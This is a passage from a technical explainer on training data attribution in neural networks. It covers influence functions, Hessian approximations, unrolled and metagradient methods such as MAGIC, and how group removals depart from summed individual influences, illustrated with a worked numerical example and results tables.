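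The *non-convergence gap* comes from stopping training before the gradient reaches zero. If training then continued without the example, the model would change mostly because of the extra training. Bae and colleagues regard this part of the change as a nuisance, and argue that the influence function is more useful than retraining because it leaves this part out.

The other two parts are errors in the calculation. *Linearisation error* is the difference between the effect of fully removing an example and the effect extrapolated from the derivative. It accounts for the whole gap between 0.01 and 0.0111 in the nine-copies example. *Solver error* comes from approximating the product with the inverse Hessian.

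To separate the three gaps from the two errors, Bae and colleagues define the *proximal Bregman response function* (PBRF). It gives the parameters that minimise

(1/N) Σⱼ D(f(θ, xⱼ), f(θˢ, xⱼ)) − (1/N) ℓ(zᵢ; θ) + (λ/2)‖θ − θˢ‖²

In this formula, f(θ, xⱼ) is the network's output on input xⱼ, and N is the number of training examples. D is a Bregman divergence, which measures how far a new output is from the trained model's output. For squared error and the usual classification loss, minimising the first term is equivalent to training on the model's own predictions instead of the original labels. The second term removes example i by subtracting its loss, and the third is the damping penalty. Without the second term, θˢ would be the minimum, even if the original training stopped early.

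The PBRF includes compensating feedback, in which each training example pulls the model back towards its current prediction for that example. In real retraining, the pull is towards the example's label instead.

In their experiments, Bae and colleagues removed 20 randomly chosen training examples, one at a time. For logistic regression, the influence estimates had a correlation of 0.999 with retraining. For a multilayer perceptron (a plain network of fully connected layers), the correlation was 0.03 with retraining and 0.97 with the PBRF. They then compared five networks trained on a tenth of MNIST. Each cell gives the ordinary (Pearson) correlation with the influence estimates, followed by the rank (Spearman) correlation:

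| Compared with | Multilayer perceptron | LeNet | AlexNet | VGG13 | ResNet-20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining from scratch | −0.55 / 0.01 | −0.19 / 0.12 | −0.16 / −0.08 | 0.45 / −0.07 | 0.09 / −0.06 |
| Retraining from the trained parameters | 0.22 / 0.35 | 0.32 / 0.25 | 0.51 / 0.58 | −0.28 / −0.51 | 0.02 / 0.09 |
| PBRF | 0.98 / 0.99 | 0.93 / 0.52 | 0.99 / 0.99 | 0.98 / 0.77 | 0.81 / 0.76 |

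With 20 removals per network, the individual correlations with retraining are imprecise. The perceptron's −0.55 is probably due to one or two outlying examples, since its rank correlation is 0.01. But the contrast with the last row appears in all five networks. Bae and colleagues found that the three gaps were larger than the two errors in every kind of neural network they tried, including a small transformer language model, where the non-convergence gap was the largest.

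These results look much worse than Koh and Liang's 0.86. This may be partly because a randomly chosen example usually has a tiny effect, which retraining noise can easily hide. *Better Hessians Matter* (Hong, Mlodozeniec and colleagues, 2025) cites later work that attributes much of the leave-one-out error to this noise.

Bae and colleagues propose judging influence functions against the PBRF instead of exact retraining, because uses such as finding mislabelled examples don't depend on exact retraining. That seems fair when a person will check the search results. It is less convincing for someone who plans to delete data and retrain, since she needs to know what the new model will do. Agreement with the PBRF shows that the calculation is accurate, but not that the three gaps are small in her case.

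Changing the settings mostly reduces one part of the mismatch while increasing another. More damping reduces the linearisation and solver errors but widens the proximity gap. Wider networks have less linearisation error, and longer training narrows the non-convergence gap. A stronger penalty on large parameters reduced all five parts, presumably because it makes the loss closer to convex.

Two recent papers adopt the narrower reading and treat their influence scores as approximations to the PBRF. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) traces a language model's grammar to its training sentences, and *Steering by Influence* (2026) uses influence scores to weight the data for steering a model.

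### Approximating the Hessian in large models

A model with a billion parameters has a Hessian H with 10¹⁸ entries, which makes it far too large to store, let alone invert. For smaller networks, Koh and Liang avoided forming the matrix. Multiplying H by a vector takes about as much computation as a gradient, and a solver can find H⁻¹∇f from many such products, once per test question. The influence of each training example is then the dot product of H⁻¹∇f with that example's gradient.

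For large language models, researchers usually replace H with a simpler matrix. Each simplification leaves out part of the resistance to refitting.

Most begin with the *Gauss-Newton* matrix:

G = Σⱼ Jⱼᵀ Bⱼ Jⱼ

Jⱼ contains the derivatives of the network's outputs on example j with respect to the parameters, and Bⱼ contains the second derivatives of the loss with respect to those outputs. G is what the Hessian would be if the outputs were linear in the parameters, so it leaves out how Jⱼ changes during refitting. The omitted term is negligible when the model fits its training examples almost perfectly. For the usual losses, G never has negative curvature, so any positive damping makes it invertible.

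The next simplification treats each layer separately by setting the curvature between layers to zero. Suppose the prediction is the sum of two parameters in different layers, the loss has curvature 1 in that prediction, and a penalty adds curvature 0.1 for each parameter. If the removed example has a gradient of 1 for both parameters, each should move by 1/2.1, changing the prediction by 0.95. With the layers treated separately, each moves by 1/1.1 and the prediction changes by 1.82. This is nearly twice as much because each layer's shift is calculated as if the other layer stayed fixed.

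A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million parameters, so its curvature block has 10¹² entries. *K-FAC* (Kronecker-factored approximate curvature) replaces the block with two matrices of a million entries each. One contains the average products of the layer's input activations, and the other contains the average products of the gradients at its outputs. Combining them reproduces the block exactly only if the activations and gradients are statistically independent. Hong and colleagues point out that K-FAC therefore misses cases in which the same examples produce both large activations and large gradients. The estimated refit may then move the parameters too little in some directions and too far in others.

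*EK-FAC* keeps the directions that K-FAC finds within each layer but makes another pass through the data to remeasure the curvature along each one. This corrects the curvature values but not any errors in the directions.

TrackStar, a method described in *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026), uses the *autocorrelation* of the gradients, which is the average product of each example's gradient with itself. This requires no second derivatives, but it can badly understate the resistance of examples that the model already fits well, because their gradients are small. In the nine-copies example, the squared gradients add up to 0.09, while the copies' true curvature is 9. The understatement can change the order of examples because it differs between well-fitted and poorly fitted ones. TrackStar also mixes in the gradients of the test questions to reduce the weight of features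 that most of the questions share, so its matrix isn't purely an estimate of refitting.

The simplest choice is the identity matrix, which leaves out the refitting entirely. The score is then a similarity between two gradients, with every direction equally free to move. (Adding up gradient dot products over the course of training is a related method with a different justification.)

Sindlinger and colleagues also scale the gradients to unit length in every method they compare, so that examples with very large gradients don't dominate. The resulting scores can rank examples but no longer predict the size of an ablation effect.

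Some implementations leave out whole sets of parameters. *Detecting Contaminated Code-Generation Prompt Batches via Influence Functions* (2026) applies K-FAC only to the fully connected layers within each transformer block, excluding the attention, embedding and normalisation parameters. This in effect treats the excluded parameters as fixed while the others refit.

### How much each approximation costs in accuracy

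Hong and colleagues measured how much each simplification degrades the attributions, using networks small enough to compute the full Hessian. They trained multilayer perceptrons on 1,617 images of digits, each 8 by 8 pixels, with about 5,000 retrainings per setting. They scored the attributions with the *linear datamodeling score* (LDS), the rank correlation between predicted and actual outputs of models retrained on many subsets of the data. A method's prediction for a subset is the sum of the scores it assigns to the examples in that subset.

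More accurate curvature generally gave higher scores. The full Hessian and the Gauss-Newton matrix did best, followed by separate layers, EK-FAC and K-FAC. For a network with eight layers, the table divides the total decline from the full Hessian to K-FAC among the four steps:

| Step | Share of curvature error, 10 epochs | Share of LDS loss, 10 epochs | Share of curvature error, 1,000 epochs | Share of LDS loss, 1,000 epochs |
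|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hessian to Gauss-Newton | 3.5% | 71.6% | 0.04% | 5.2% |
| Gauss-Newton to separate layers | 6.7% | 13.1% | 8.3% | 47.0% |
| Separate layers to EK-FAC | 29.6% | −2.3% (a gain) | 50.7% | 8.7% |
| EK-FAC to K-FAC | 60.2% | 17.6% | 41.0% | 39.2% |

After 10 epochs (passes through the training data), the Gauss-Newton step accounted for little of the curvature error but most of the drop in score. This fits the theory, since the term this step omits is largest when the model still fits its data badly. After 1,000 epochs, treating the layers separately lowered the score the most. A small error in the curvature matrix can therefore matter more for attribution than a large one, depending on which part of the refitting it removes.

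The networks were tiny and included no transformers, so these shares may not carry over to language models. Sindlinger and colleagues found almost no benefit from the eigenvalue correction in their GPT-2-type models. EK-FAC and K-FAC ranked the training sentences nearly identically, with rank correlations of at least 0.97. At the better of two damping settings, an average of 56.1% of the top ten sentences under EK-FAC contained the relevant grammatical feature, compared with 55.9% under K-FAC. This test measures whether a method retrieves relevant sentences, not whether it predicts the result of retraining.

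### More accurate inverse-Hessian products

*Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (Wang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) combines an iterative solver with EK-FAC. The solver adds up a *Neumann series*, the matrix version of the geometric series. For the nine copies, with a step size of 0.05, its first three estimates of the shift are 0.005, 0.0075 and 0.00875, each halving the remaining distance to 0.01. Along a direction with curvature 0.1 instead of 10, the solver would need about 140 steps of the same size to halve the distance. Curvature varies widely between directions in large networks, so without EK-FAC the solver can take thousands of steps.

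ASTRA starts from the EK-FAC answer and corrects it in steps, using products with the actual Gauss-Newton matrix, which include the curvature between layers. It also uses EK-FAC to rescale each step so that all directions converge at more similar speeds. A few hundred steps were enough in the experiments.

ASTRA improved the LDS in almost every setting, reaching about 0.5 in many and often about 0.6 when Wang and colleagues averaged the scores over several trained models. The gain was largest for a convolutional network on CIFAR-10, where averaging ASTRA's scores gave an LDS of 0.6, compared with 0.25 for influence functions with EK-FAC. EK-FAC makes additional assumptions for convolutional layers, which may explain its poor result there.

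An LDS of 0.5 is consistent with the near-zero correlations that Bae and colleagues found. The LDS test retrained models on random halves of the data and averaged the outcomes over random seeds, so the effects were much larger and the noise smaller than for a single removed example. The LDS is also a rank correlation, so a high score doesn't mean that the estimates are the right size.

Wang and colleagues also explain why stopping a plain solver early does harm. Stopping after J steps of size α is roughly equivalent to adding damping of 1/(αJ). With a step size of 0.01 and 1,000 steps, the added damping is 0.1, enough to suppress most of the movement along flat (low-curvature) directions. The LDS fell markedly when they kept only the high-curvature directions, so the flat directions contain much of the useful information. This is a reason for caution about heavy damping and about methods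 that compress gradients by discarding low-curvature directions.

Damping is still chosen partly by trial and error. *Taming Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Data Attribution* (2025) reports that as damping increases, the LDS often rises to a single peak and then falls, and it gives a way to choose the damping without retraining models. *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (2025) avoids the inverse by using a probability distribution over parameters near the trained ones. The leading term of its estimate is still the damped influence function, where the damping is how strongly the distribution is pulled towards the trained parameters.

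Even with a better inverse, searching a data set for influential examples requires the gradient of every example. *LoRIF* (2026) identifies storing or recomputing these gradients as a separate bottleneck. *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection* (2026) aims to store them in compressed form, so that each new question doesn't require another backward pass over the training data.

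## Tracing an example's effect through the rest of training

An influence function describes how a model at a minimum would move to a new minimum if an example were removed. Real training runs often stop well short of a minimum, and each example enters the run at particular steps. *Unrolling* differentiates through the recorded training steps, so it doesn't assume a minimum or need an inverse Hessian.

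### How later steps undo an early change

Suppose that someone leaves example i out of the batch at step s and changes nothing else. The parameters after that step then differ from the original ones by ηₛ∇ℓ(zᵢ; θₛ). Call this displacement d. At the next step both runs use the same batch, but they compute its gradient at slightly different points. To first order the two gradients differ by Hd, where H is the Hessian of that batch's loss. After the step, the displacement is therefore

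d − ηHd = (I − ηH)d

Each later step multiplies the displacement by another factor of this kind. If n is the last step, the estimated change in the behaviour f is

f(0) − f(1) ≈ ηₛ ∇f(θₙ₊₁)ᵀ · (I − ηₙHₙ) ⋯ (I − ηₛ₊₁Hₛ₊₁) · ∇ℓ(zᵢ; θₛ)

The formula for removing the example from the whole run sums one such term for every step whose batch included it. Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, credit the formula to Hara and colleagues, who derived it in 2019 for *stochastic gradient descent* (SGD), the plain training rule that subtracts a multiple of each batch's gradient from the model's parameters.

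Along a direction with curvature σ, each factor equals 1 − ησ and multiplies the displacement by that amount. With a learning rate of 0.05 and a curvature of 10, the factor is 0.5, so every later step halves the displacement. With a curvature of 0.01, it is 0.9995, and 95% of the displacement remains after 100 steps. Where the curvature is negative, the factor is greater than 1, so later steps enlarge the displacement.

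The nine-copies example has a curvature of 10 at its minimum, θ = 0.9. If we leave one copy out of a single step at a learning rate of 0.05, θ ends that step 0.005 too low. One step later it is 0.0025 too low, and after ten more steps the difference is about 0.0000024.

Removing the copy permanently adds a push of 0.005 at every step. With the parameters frozen at 0.9, these pushes add up to a predicted shift of 0.5 after 100 steps. Retraining on the other eight copies shifts θ by only 0.0111.

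| Steps after the removal | Pushes summed with θ frozen | Unrolled estimate | Actual shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| 3 | 0.015 | 0.00875 | 0.00926 |
| 10 | 0.05 | 0.00999 | 0.01108 |
| 100 | 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.01111 |

The frozen sum ends up 45 times too large because it does not account for the other copies pulling θ up more strongly as it falls. The unrolled estimate includes this effect and converges to 0.01, the same value as the influence function. Both are slightly smaller than the actual shift because they use a factor of 0.5, while the factor without the removed copy is 0.55.

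In *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues prove that unrolling also converges to influence functions for losses with many minima. Their conditions include a learning rate that shrinks at a suitable pace and a run that settles into a local minimum. The unrolled result may also contain a component along directions in which the loss is perfectly flat, where nothing restores a displacement and the result depends on the history of the run. If training approaches a saddle point instead, they expect the derivative to diverge. An influence function therefore approximates unrolling on the assumption that training has gone on long enough. Mlodozeniec and colleagues report that unrolling tends to do better in experiments but takes more computation.

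### Gradient products without the restoring force

TracIn, which Pruthi and colleagues introduced in 2020, omits the product of factors. For each saved checkpoint it takes the dot product of the training example's gradient and the test question's gradient, multiplies it by the learning rate, and adds up the results:

Σₜ ηₜ ∇ℓ(z_test; θₜ)ᵀ ∇ℓ(zᵢ; θₜ)

Each term approximates how much the example lowered the test loss at that point in training. This is a reasonable way to divide up the progress during a run, but it counts an early reduction in full even if later steps reversed it.

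In the nine-copies example, suppose training starts at θ = 0 and runs for 100 steps, with a checkpoint at each one. By TracIn's estimate, each copy lowers the loss on an identical test point by about 0.12, but removing one copy and retraining raises that loss by 0.0012. Another 100 steps would hardly move θ, but they would add 0.05 to each copy's TracIn score, because the copy's gradient still opposes the penalty's.

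The simplest version uses only the final checkpoint, which leaves a single gradient dot product. This is often the only option, because people who download a published model usually have neither its earlier checkpoints nor its training program. In *Final-Model-Only Data Attribution with a Unifying View of Gradient-Based Methods*, Wei, Padhi and colleagues (2024) propose *further training* as the standard for judging attributions in this situation. One continues training the final model on all the data and, separately, on all the data except example i. The example's score is the difference between the two resulting models' outputs, averaged over many random orders of the data.

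This standard measures how sensitive the finished model still is to an example, which can differ from how much the example contributed during training. An example could have had a large effect by steering early training towards one minimum instead of another, even if the finished model is no longer very sensitive to it.

Wei and colleagues compared eight gradient-based methods against further training on four tables of numerical data, CIFAR-10 images and sentences labelled by sentiment. They left out 50 or 100 training examples per data set, one at a time, and averaged over 100 random seeds. They compared the lists of scores using cosine similarity, which ignores their overall scale.

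Gradient dot products started with some of the highest similarities, then became less accurate as training continued. Influence functions computed with an iterative solver held steady or improved, but never matched the gradient products at their best. The gradient products may start well because, after a single step, there has been no displacement to undo, as in the first row of the table above. Their later decline probably comes in part from restoring forces that differ between directions, so that some examples' effects last longer than others'. A uniform overestimate like the one in the nine-copies example can't explain the decline, since cosine similarity ignores scale.

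Damping connects influence functions to gradient dot products. Very heavy damping turns the inverse Hessian into a multiple of the identity matrix, which reduces the influence function to a gradient dot product. Wei and colleagues suggest that an intermediate amount might combine the early accuracy of the gradient dot product with the steadiness of the influence function. A method's name doesn't reliably indicate which of the two it behaves like. DataInf is an approximate influence function, but in their tests it gave nearly the same scores as the gradient dot product, with a similarity typically above 0.95.

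All the methods did much worse on the image and sentence data sets than on the tabular ones. Wei and colleagues concede that the scores for those two data sets arguably don't resemble the effects of further training at all. They also leave open how much further training to use, which affects how the methods rank.

### Errors from the wrong optimizer

The factor I − ηH describes SGD, but most language models train with AdamW. AdamW keeps running averages of each parameter's gradient and squared gradient, and divides the first by the square root of the second to compute each update. Removing an example from one batch changes both averages, which affects later steps too. Because the example's gradient also affects the scaling of the step, removing it doesn't simply shift the parameters in proportion to that gradient, as it would in SGD.

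Deng and colleagues therefore developed AdamW-influence, which tracks the displacement of the parameters and both averages together. It needs about three times as much computation and working memory as the SGD version. To test it, they removed an example from a single training step, replayed the remaining steps, and measured the change in loss on held-out data. The table gives the rank correlation between the predicted and measured changes for models trained with AdamW.

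| Model and data | Learning rate | AdamW-influence | SGD formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron, MNIST | 0.001 | 0.205 | 0.075 |
| | 0.0001 | 0.294 | 0.242 |
| | 0.00001 | 0.786 | 0.715 |
| Convolutional network, MNIST | 0.001 | 0.090 | 0.015 |
| | 0.0001 | 0.511 | 0.122 |
| | 0.00001 | 0.791 | 0.526 |
| GPT-2, WikiText-2 | 0.0001 | 0.734 | 0.372 |
| | 0.00005 | 0.825 | 0.432 |
| | 0.00001 | 0.842 | 0.480 |
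| Llama 3.2-1B, Alpaca | 0.000006 | 0.276 | 0.156 |
| | 0.000002 | 0.342 | 0.197 |
| | 0.0000005 | 0.665 | 0.330 |

Matching the optimizer helped in every row, but both methods did poorly at the highest learning rates on MNIST. Deng and colleagues attribute this to the larger steps that a higher learning rate produces, which make the straight-line approximation less accurate, and to the errors accumulating over the remaining steps. When examples were removed near the end of training, AdamW-influence ranked those within a batch almost perfectly at all three rates.

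A low learning rate also makes the task easier in a less useful way, because a model whose parameters barely change will behave almost linearly. The MNIST runs lasted fewer than 100 steps, and at a rate of 0.00001 AdamW could move each parameter by only about 0.001 in that time. The GPT-2 figures are more encouraging because that model started from pretrained parameters, and low rates are normal in that setting.

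Deng and colleagues also give a formula for the likely size of the error in each example's estimate, using only quantities from the original run. On MNIST, the predicted sizes had rank correlations of 0.83 to 0.89 with the actual errors, so an example whose estimate has a large predicted error is a good candidate for a real ablation.

Using the scores to select data during training involves the same trade-off. Predicting an example's benefit more steps ahead captures more of its later effect but accumulates more error. In a small MNIST test, the best number of steps was 5 at a learning rate of 0.01, 10 at 0.001 and 25 at 0.0001.

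Deng and colleagues attribute most of the error that remains after the AdamW correction to the first-order expansion. But their calculation approximates the Hessian by products of gradients, which in the nine-copies example understates the copies' curvature a hundredfold. For the larger models, it also tracks only random subsets of the parameters. The remaining error therefore comes from both these approximations and the basic limits of a linear estimate.

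### MAGIC and exact metagradients

A *metagradient* is the exact derivative of a trained model's output with respect to a choice made before training, in this case the weights of the examples. MAGIC, the method that Ilyas and Engstrom proposed, uses it as the linear estimate, with no approximation to the Hessian or the optimizer. An algorithm called REPLAY computes it by going backwards through the run:

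1. Take the derivative of the behaviour with respect to the final parameters, together with any running averages that the optimizer keeps.
2. Load the state and the batch from the last training step, and calculate how each example's weight in that step affected the behaviour.
3. Carry the derivative back through the step, to find how the behaviour depends on the state just before it.
4. Do the same for every earlier step, and add up each example's contributions.

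For SGD, carrying the derivative back one step multiplies it by I − ηH. In the nine-copies example, with θ itself as the behaviour, the derivative is 1 at the end of training and halves with each step back. Multiplying each value by the push of 0.005 and adding up the results gives 0.01 again. Each step requires only the product of the Hessian H with one vector, so the software doesn't have to build H itself.

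A long run has too many intermediate states to store. For a run of T steps, REPLAY keeps only about log T states at a time and recreates the others by repeating parts of training. This takes on the order of T log T training steps in total.

One pass backwards gives the effect of every training example on one behaviour. For one CIFAR-10 test image, it took 15 minutes on a single A100 processor, while influence functions with EK-FAC were 20 to 100 times slower. With many test images, EK-FAC is faster because its running time stays roughly constant. Mlodozeniec and colleagues instead differentiate forwards, updating the displacement alongside the parameters as the model trains. This gives the effect of one example on every behaviour and doesn't require storing the earlier states.

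An exact derivative is useful only if it stays roughly the same when the data weights change slightly. Ilyas and Engstrom therefore require training to have this property, which they call *smoothness*. In a smooth run, doubling a small change in an example's weight roughly doubles its effect on the output. Many standard training recipes are not smooth, and finding a smooth variant can take work. Ilyas and Engstrom found that starting the attribution after a few hundred training steps was often enough, but the scores then leave out the data from those steps.

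### Scoring predictions against retraining

Most tests of these methods use the LDS, with m random subsets that each leave out the same fraction of the training examples. For a subset with weights w, the linear prediction of the behaviour is

f̂(w) = f(1) + Σᵢ (wᵢ − 1) · ∂f/∂wᵢ

where f(1) is the behaviour with all the weights at 1, and the derivatives are also taken there. With ρ for the rank correlation, the score is

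LDS = ρ([f̂(w⁽¹⁾), …, f̂(w⁽ᵐ⁾)], [f(w⁽¹⁾), …, f(w⁽ᵐ⁾)])

The score is usually averaged over many test questions. If a method predicts loss increases of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.2 for three subsets and the real increases are 0.01, 0.03 and 0.02, it gets a perfect score of 1 even though its predictions are ten times too large. The score also depends on the fraction of data removed and on whether the retrained models share a random seed, so scores from different papers may not be comparable.

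Ilyas and Engstrom fixed the starting parameters and the order of the data, then dropped a random 1% of the examples. For a ResNet-9 image classifier trained on CIFAR-10, MAGIC reached an LDS of 0.96, while existing methods reached about 0.25. For Gemma-2B, a language model fine-tuned on instructions, MAGIC reached 0.97 and existing methods did no better than guessing. MAGIC also predicted the actual losses closely, while the predictions from EK-FAC and from TRAK, a method based on compressed gradients, were not of the right order of magnitude. The comparison somewhat disadvantages these older methods, which are designed to predict the average over many runs rather than the outcome of one.

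MAGIC's scores fell when Ilyas and Engstrom dropped 20% of the data. Its derivative accounts for how the whole training process responds to a change in the data weights, it follows the actual optimizer, and the fixed seed rules out chance differences between runs. Apart from rounding errors, the only remaining source of error is that the slope changes as the dropped examples' weights go from 1 to 0. Ilyas and Engstrom call this curvature in the space of data weights, as distinct from the curvature of the loss that the Hessian measures. Dropping 10,000 of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 images sets twenty times as many weights to zero as dropping 500, so the linear approximation has to extrapolate much further, and a more precise derivative at full weight wouldn't reduce the resulting error.

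The amount of curvature varies greatly between training runs. Chen and colleagues also calculated exact MAGIC scores for a ResNet-9 and got an LDS of 0.91 with 1% removed and 0.78 with 5% removed. For a language model with 92 million parameters, fine-tuned on 2,048 passages from children's stories, the scores were 0.995 and 0.996. Short fine-tuning from a fixed starting point seems to be close to linear in the data weights, at least for random removals. (A group of similar examples can be a much harder case.)

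### Cheaper approximations for long runs and many questions

SOURCE, which Bae, Lin, Lorraine and Grosse introduced in 2024, avoids going back through every step. It divides training into a few segments and treats the gradients and the curvature as constant within each. The effect of a whole segment then has a simple formula. Along a direction with curvature σ, a constant gradient that acts for K steps at rate η produces a displacement equal to that gradient multiplied by roughly

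(1 − (1 − ησ)ᴷ) / σ

As the number of steps K grows, this multiplier approaches the influence function's 1/σ, and it does so quickly in steep directions. In a flat direction with a curvature of 0.01, after 100 steps at a learning rate of 0.05, the multiplier is about 5, while the influence function's is 100. SOURCE therefore doesn't assume that training has converged in flat directions, but it misses any changes in curvature within a segment.

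Chen and colleagues try to reduce the computation needed to find attributions for many test questions. One REPLAY pass can start from any weighted mixture of the questions' gradients, and it returns the same weighted mixture of their attributions. With 50 passes for 500 questions, their method SPELL chooses 50 mixtures and estimates the individual attributions from the results. Each REPLAY pass requires an additional forward pass through training.

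With 1% of the data removed, SPELL reached an LDS of 0.34 on CIFAR-10 and 0.39 on the stories, well below the exact method's 0.91 and 0.995. With 100 backward passes, a fifth as many as the exact method uses, it reached 0.45 and 0.55, about half the exact method's scores.

Results from a companion method, MAGE, show that a table of attributions can be accurate overall but predict poorly for most questions. With 100 passes on CIFAR-10, MAGE reconstructed the exact table of influences with a relative error of 0.16, compared with 0.78 for SPELL, but its LDS was lower, at 0.34. The reconstruction error gives most weight to questions with large influences, while the LDS counts every question equally.

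### Training a skill from scratch

The best language-model results above come from fine-tuning, but *MathaMAGICal* (Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues, 2026) tested MAGIC on small language models that learned arithmetic from scratch. Half of the training data was web text, and half was synthetic arithmetic in four formats: worked examples, isolated facts, verbal procedures and code. The models practised multiplying and then adding, and were tested on adding and then multiplying.

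When Lee and colleagues computed attribution through all 30,518 training steps of a model with 86 million parameters, 44.7% of the scores were not finite numbers. The derivative grew by 0.4 to 0.5% with each step backwards, which compounds to a factor of more than 10⁵² over the run. Capping the derivative during the backward pass made all the scores finite, but the LDS was only 0.22 and 0.17 on two seeds. With 12 retrained subsets per seed, these values are statistically indistinguishable from chance.

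The cap changes the derivative, so these scores are no longer exact. But even an exact derivative that large would probably be of little use. If training amplifies an early change so strongly, the derivative can describe only changes far smaller than removing a block of text.

The method worked well over short stretches of training. Lee and colleagues took checkpoints from four points in the training of a 152-million-parameter model, trained each for 100 more steps on new data, and attributed only those steps. The median LDS was at least 0.99 for three of the checkpoints and 0.86 for the other, where the model first solved some of the test problems (17 out of 200). This suggests that the response to data weights is less linear while a skill is emerging.

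For the smaller model, extending the window to 400 steps lowered the LDS to −0.08. Lee and colleagues kept the amount of data fixed, so longer windows also had smaller batches, and the test can't separate the effects of window length and batch size.

A gradient dot product from a single checkpoint scored close to zero on the retrained models for which MAGIC scored 0.57 to 0.99. This is worse than Wei and colleagues' early results would suggest. One likely reason is that the dot product ignores both AdamW's rescaling and later training steps.

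### One run or the average of many

Chance differences between runs limit how accurate any prediction can be. For a prediction f̂ of the output f, the expected squared error over random seeds is

E[(f̂ − f)²] = (f̂ − E[f])² + Var(f)

A better method can reduce the first term but not the second, which is the variation between runs on identical data. Suppose the loss on a test question varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 0.05, and removing an example raises the loss by 0.01 on average. To measure that increase with a standard error of 0.005, a researcher needs 200 runs with the example and 200 without it. In the further-training experiments, the gradient-based scores agreed better with the standard as Wei and colleagues averaged over more seeds, and 10 or 20 seeds gave most of the improvement.

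Fixing the seed removes the second term. A fixed seed suits someone who asks why this particular chatbot says the library closes at six, but a developer who plans to delete the page and train a new model with a new seed needs the average effect. Ilyas and Engstrom point out that a perfect method for single runs would also give the average if repeated over many seeds, but a method that predicts only the average can't recover the effect in one run.

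Mlodozeniec and colleagues doubt that fixing the seed is usually the better choice. Training can be chaotic, so a small change to the data may send a run towards a different minimum even if everything else stays the same. Deleting an example can also shift all the later examples into different batches, whereas setting its weight to zero, as Chen and colleagues do, leaves the batches unchanged. In Mlodozeniec and colleagues' experiments, influence functions were more useful for predicting what happens across runs than for predicting a single fixed-seed run.

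Mlodozeniec and colleagues propose *distributional attribution*, which predicts how removing an example changes the whole distribution of outcomes over seeds. Suppose that the loss on a test question is 1 in half of the runs and 3 in the other half, but always 2 when a certain example is missing. Removing the example leaves the average loss unchanged but eliminates all the variation. To estimate the new distribution, they train several models, calculate the unrolled shift for each, and add it to that model's output. For a small network that predicts the strength of concrete, the shifted outputs were closer to the distribution from actual retraining than the original outputs were.

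Lee and colleagues found that the ranking of individual blocks of text depended almost entirely on the run. When they scored the same blocks with a different seed, batch size or optimizer, the two sets of scores had rank correlations of −0.01 to 0.09. Patterns among the data formats carried over between runs. Worked examples and isolated facts were at least twice as common among the most helpful 5% of blocks as in the data overall, and equally overrepresented among the most harmful 5%. A developer could therefore use the scores to see which kinds of data a model is sensitive to at some stage of training, but shouldn't expect a ranking of individual blocks from one run to apply to the next.

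## Removing many training examples at once

Adding up the influences of individual training examples can give a very poor estimate of the effect of removing a whole group, such as everything from one supplier or all the records about one person.

In the nine-copies example, each copy has an estimated influence of 0.01, so the linear estimate for removing all nine is a shift of 0.09. Without the copies, only the penalty is left, so θ falls from 0.9 to 0, which is ten times the estimated shift.

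The linear estimate is too small here, whereas it was too large for the late backup, where compensation began partway through the removal. The copies pull θ back towards 1 from the start, but this pull weakens with each copy removed. By the end, the curvature has fallen from 10 to 1, and all that remains comes from the penalty.

If k copies go, they leave a net gradient of 0.1k, and the curvature of everything that remains is 10 − k. The actual shift is therefore

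0.1k / (10 − k)

Summing the influences of k removed copies gives a shift of 0.1k/10, as if those copies were still limiting the shift. This is 90% of the actual shift when one copy is removed, 50% when five are removed and 10% when nine are removed.

Measuring each copy's effect exactly wouldn't reduce the error much. Retraining without one copy shifts θ by 0.0111, and nine times that is only 0.1. Most of the error comes from assuming that the effect of removing several copies together equals the sum of their individual effects.

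*Most Influential Subset Selection* (2024) uses *amplification* to mean that a group's effect is well above the sum of its members' individual effects, and *cancellation* to mean that a group has a smaller effect than one of its subsets. Because of either one, choosing the two examples with the largest individual effects can fail to find the most influential pair. In one of the paper's regression examples, two points far from the fitted line have the largest individual effects, but removing a different pair with high leverage has a larger joint effect.

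For a single regression coefficient, *Finding Most Influential Sets* (2026) derives an exact formula for the effect of any deletion. The formula is a ratio of two quantities that each add up over the removed examples, but the ratio doesn't, so the effect of removing a group is generally not the sum of the effects of removing each example alone. The formula for the nine copies has the same form. A group can have a large effect because its gradients point the same way, or because it supplied much of the curvature that limits how far the model's parameters move.

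### Summed influences on real data

Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019), in *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*, tested how much this matters in practice. They trained logistic regressions on five data sets: hospital readmissions, spam emails, photographs of dogs and fish, handwritten digits, and sentences about chemicals and diseases. For each data set they built 1,700 groups (somewhat fewer for the digits), each containing 0.25% to 25% of the training examples, and retrained the model once without each group.

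The groups of training examples were chosen to try to make the estimates fail. In some groups, the examples shared a feature value or a class. Others came from clusters of similar inputs or similar gradients. Most consisted of examples that had a large influence, in the same direction, on the loss for one test point. Only 100 groups per data set were chosen completely at random.

The summed influences still ranked the groups of training examples well by the effect of removing them. Koh and colleagues compared predicted and actual changes in a test prediction, in the loss on a test point, and in the loss on the removed examples, and found Spearman correlations from 0.89 to 0.99. However, the predicted changes were nearly always too small, often by a wide margin.

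The exception was groups whose removal was predicted to lower the test loss. This is because the test loss curves upwards, so it lies above the influence function's straight-line estimate. When a removal raises the loss, this curvature and the larger-than-predicted shift in the parameters both add to the increase. When a removal lowers the loss, the curvature makes the fall smaller while the larger parameter shift makes it bigger, so the estimate can be too large or too small.

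Adding data also reverses the direction of the estimate's error. Adding nine more copies to the original nine has an estimated effect of 0.09 on θ but an actual effect of 0.047, because each new copy makes θ more resistant to the next.

Koh and colleagues also tested groups that arise naturally. In the chemical and disease data, each group contained the sentences labelled by one automatic rule. Ranking the rules by predicted effect on test loss gave the same order as ranking them by actual effect. In MultiNLI, a data set of 392,702 sentence pairs, each group contained the pairs written by one of 380 crowdworkers, and the correlations between predicted and actual effects were 0.77 to 0.86. The number of pairs a worker had written did not predict that worker's influence, so paying workers by volume would not have matched pay to influence.

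### When the ranking fails

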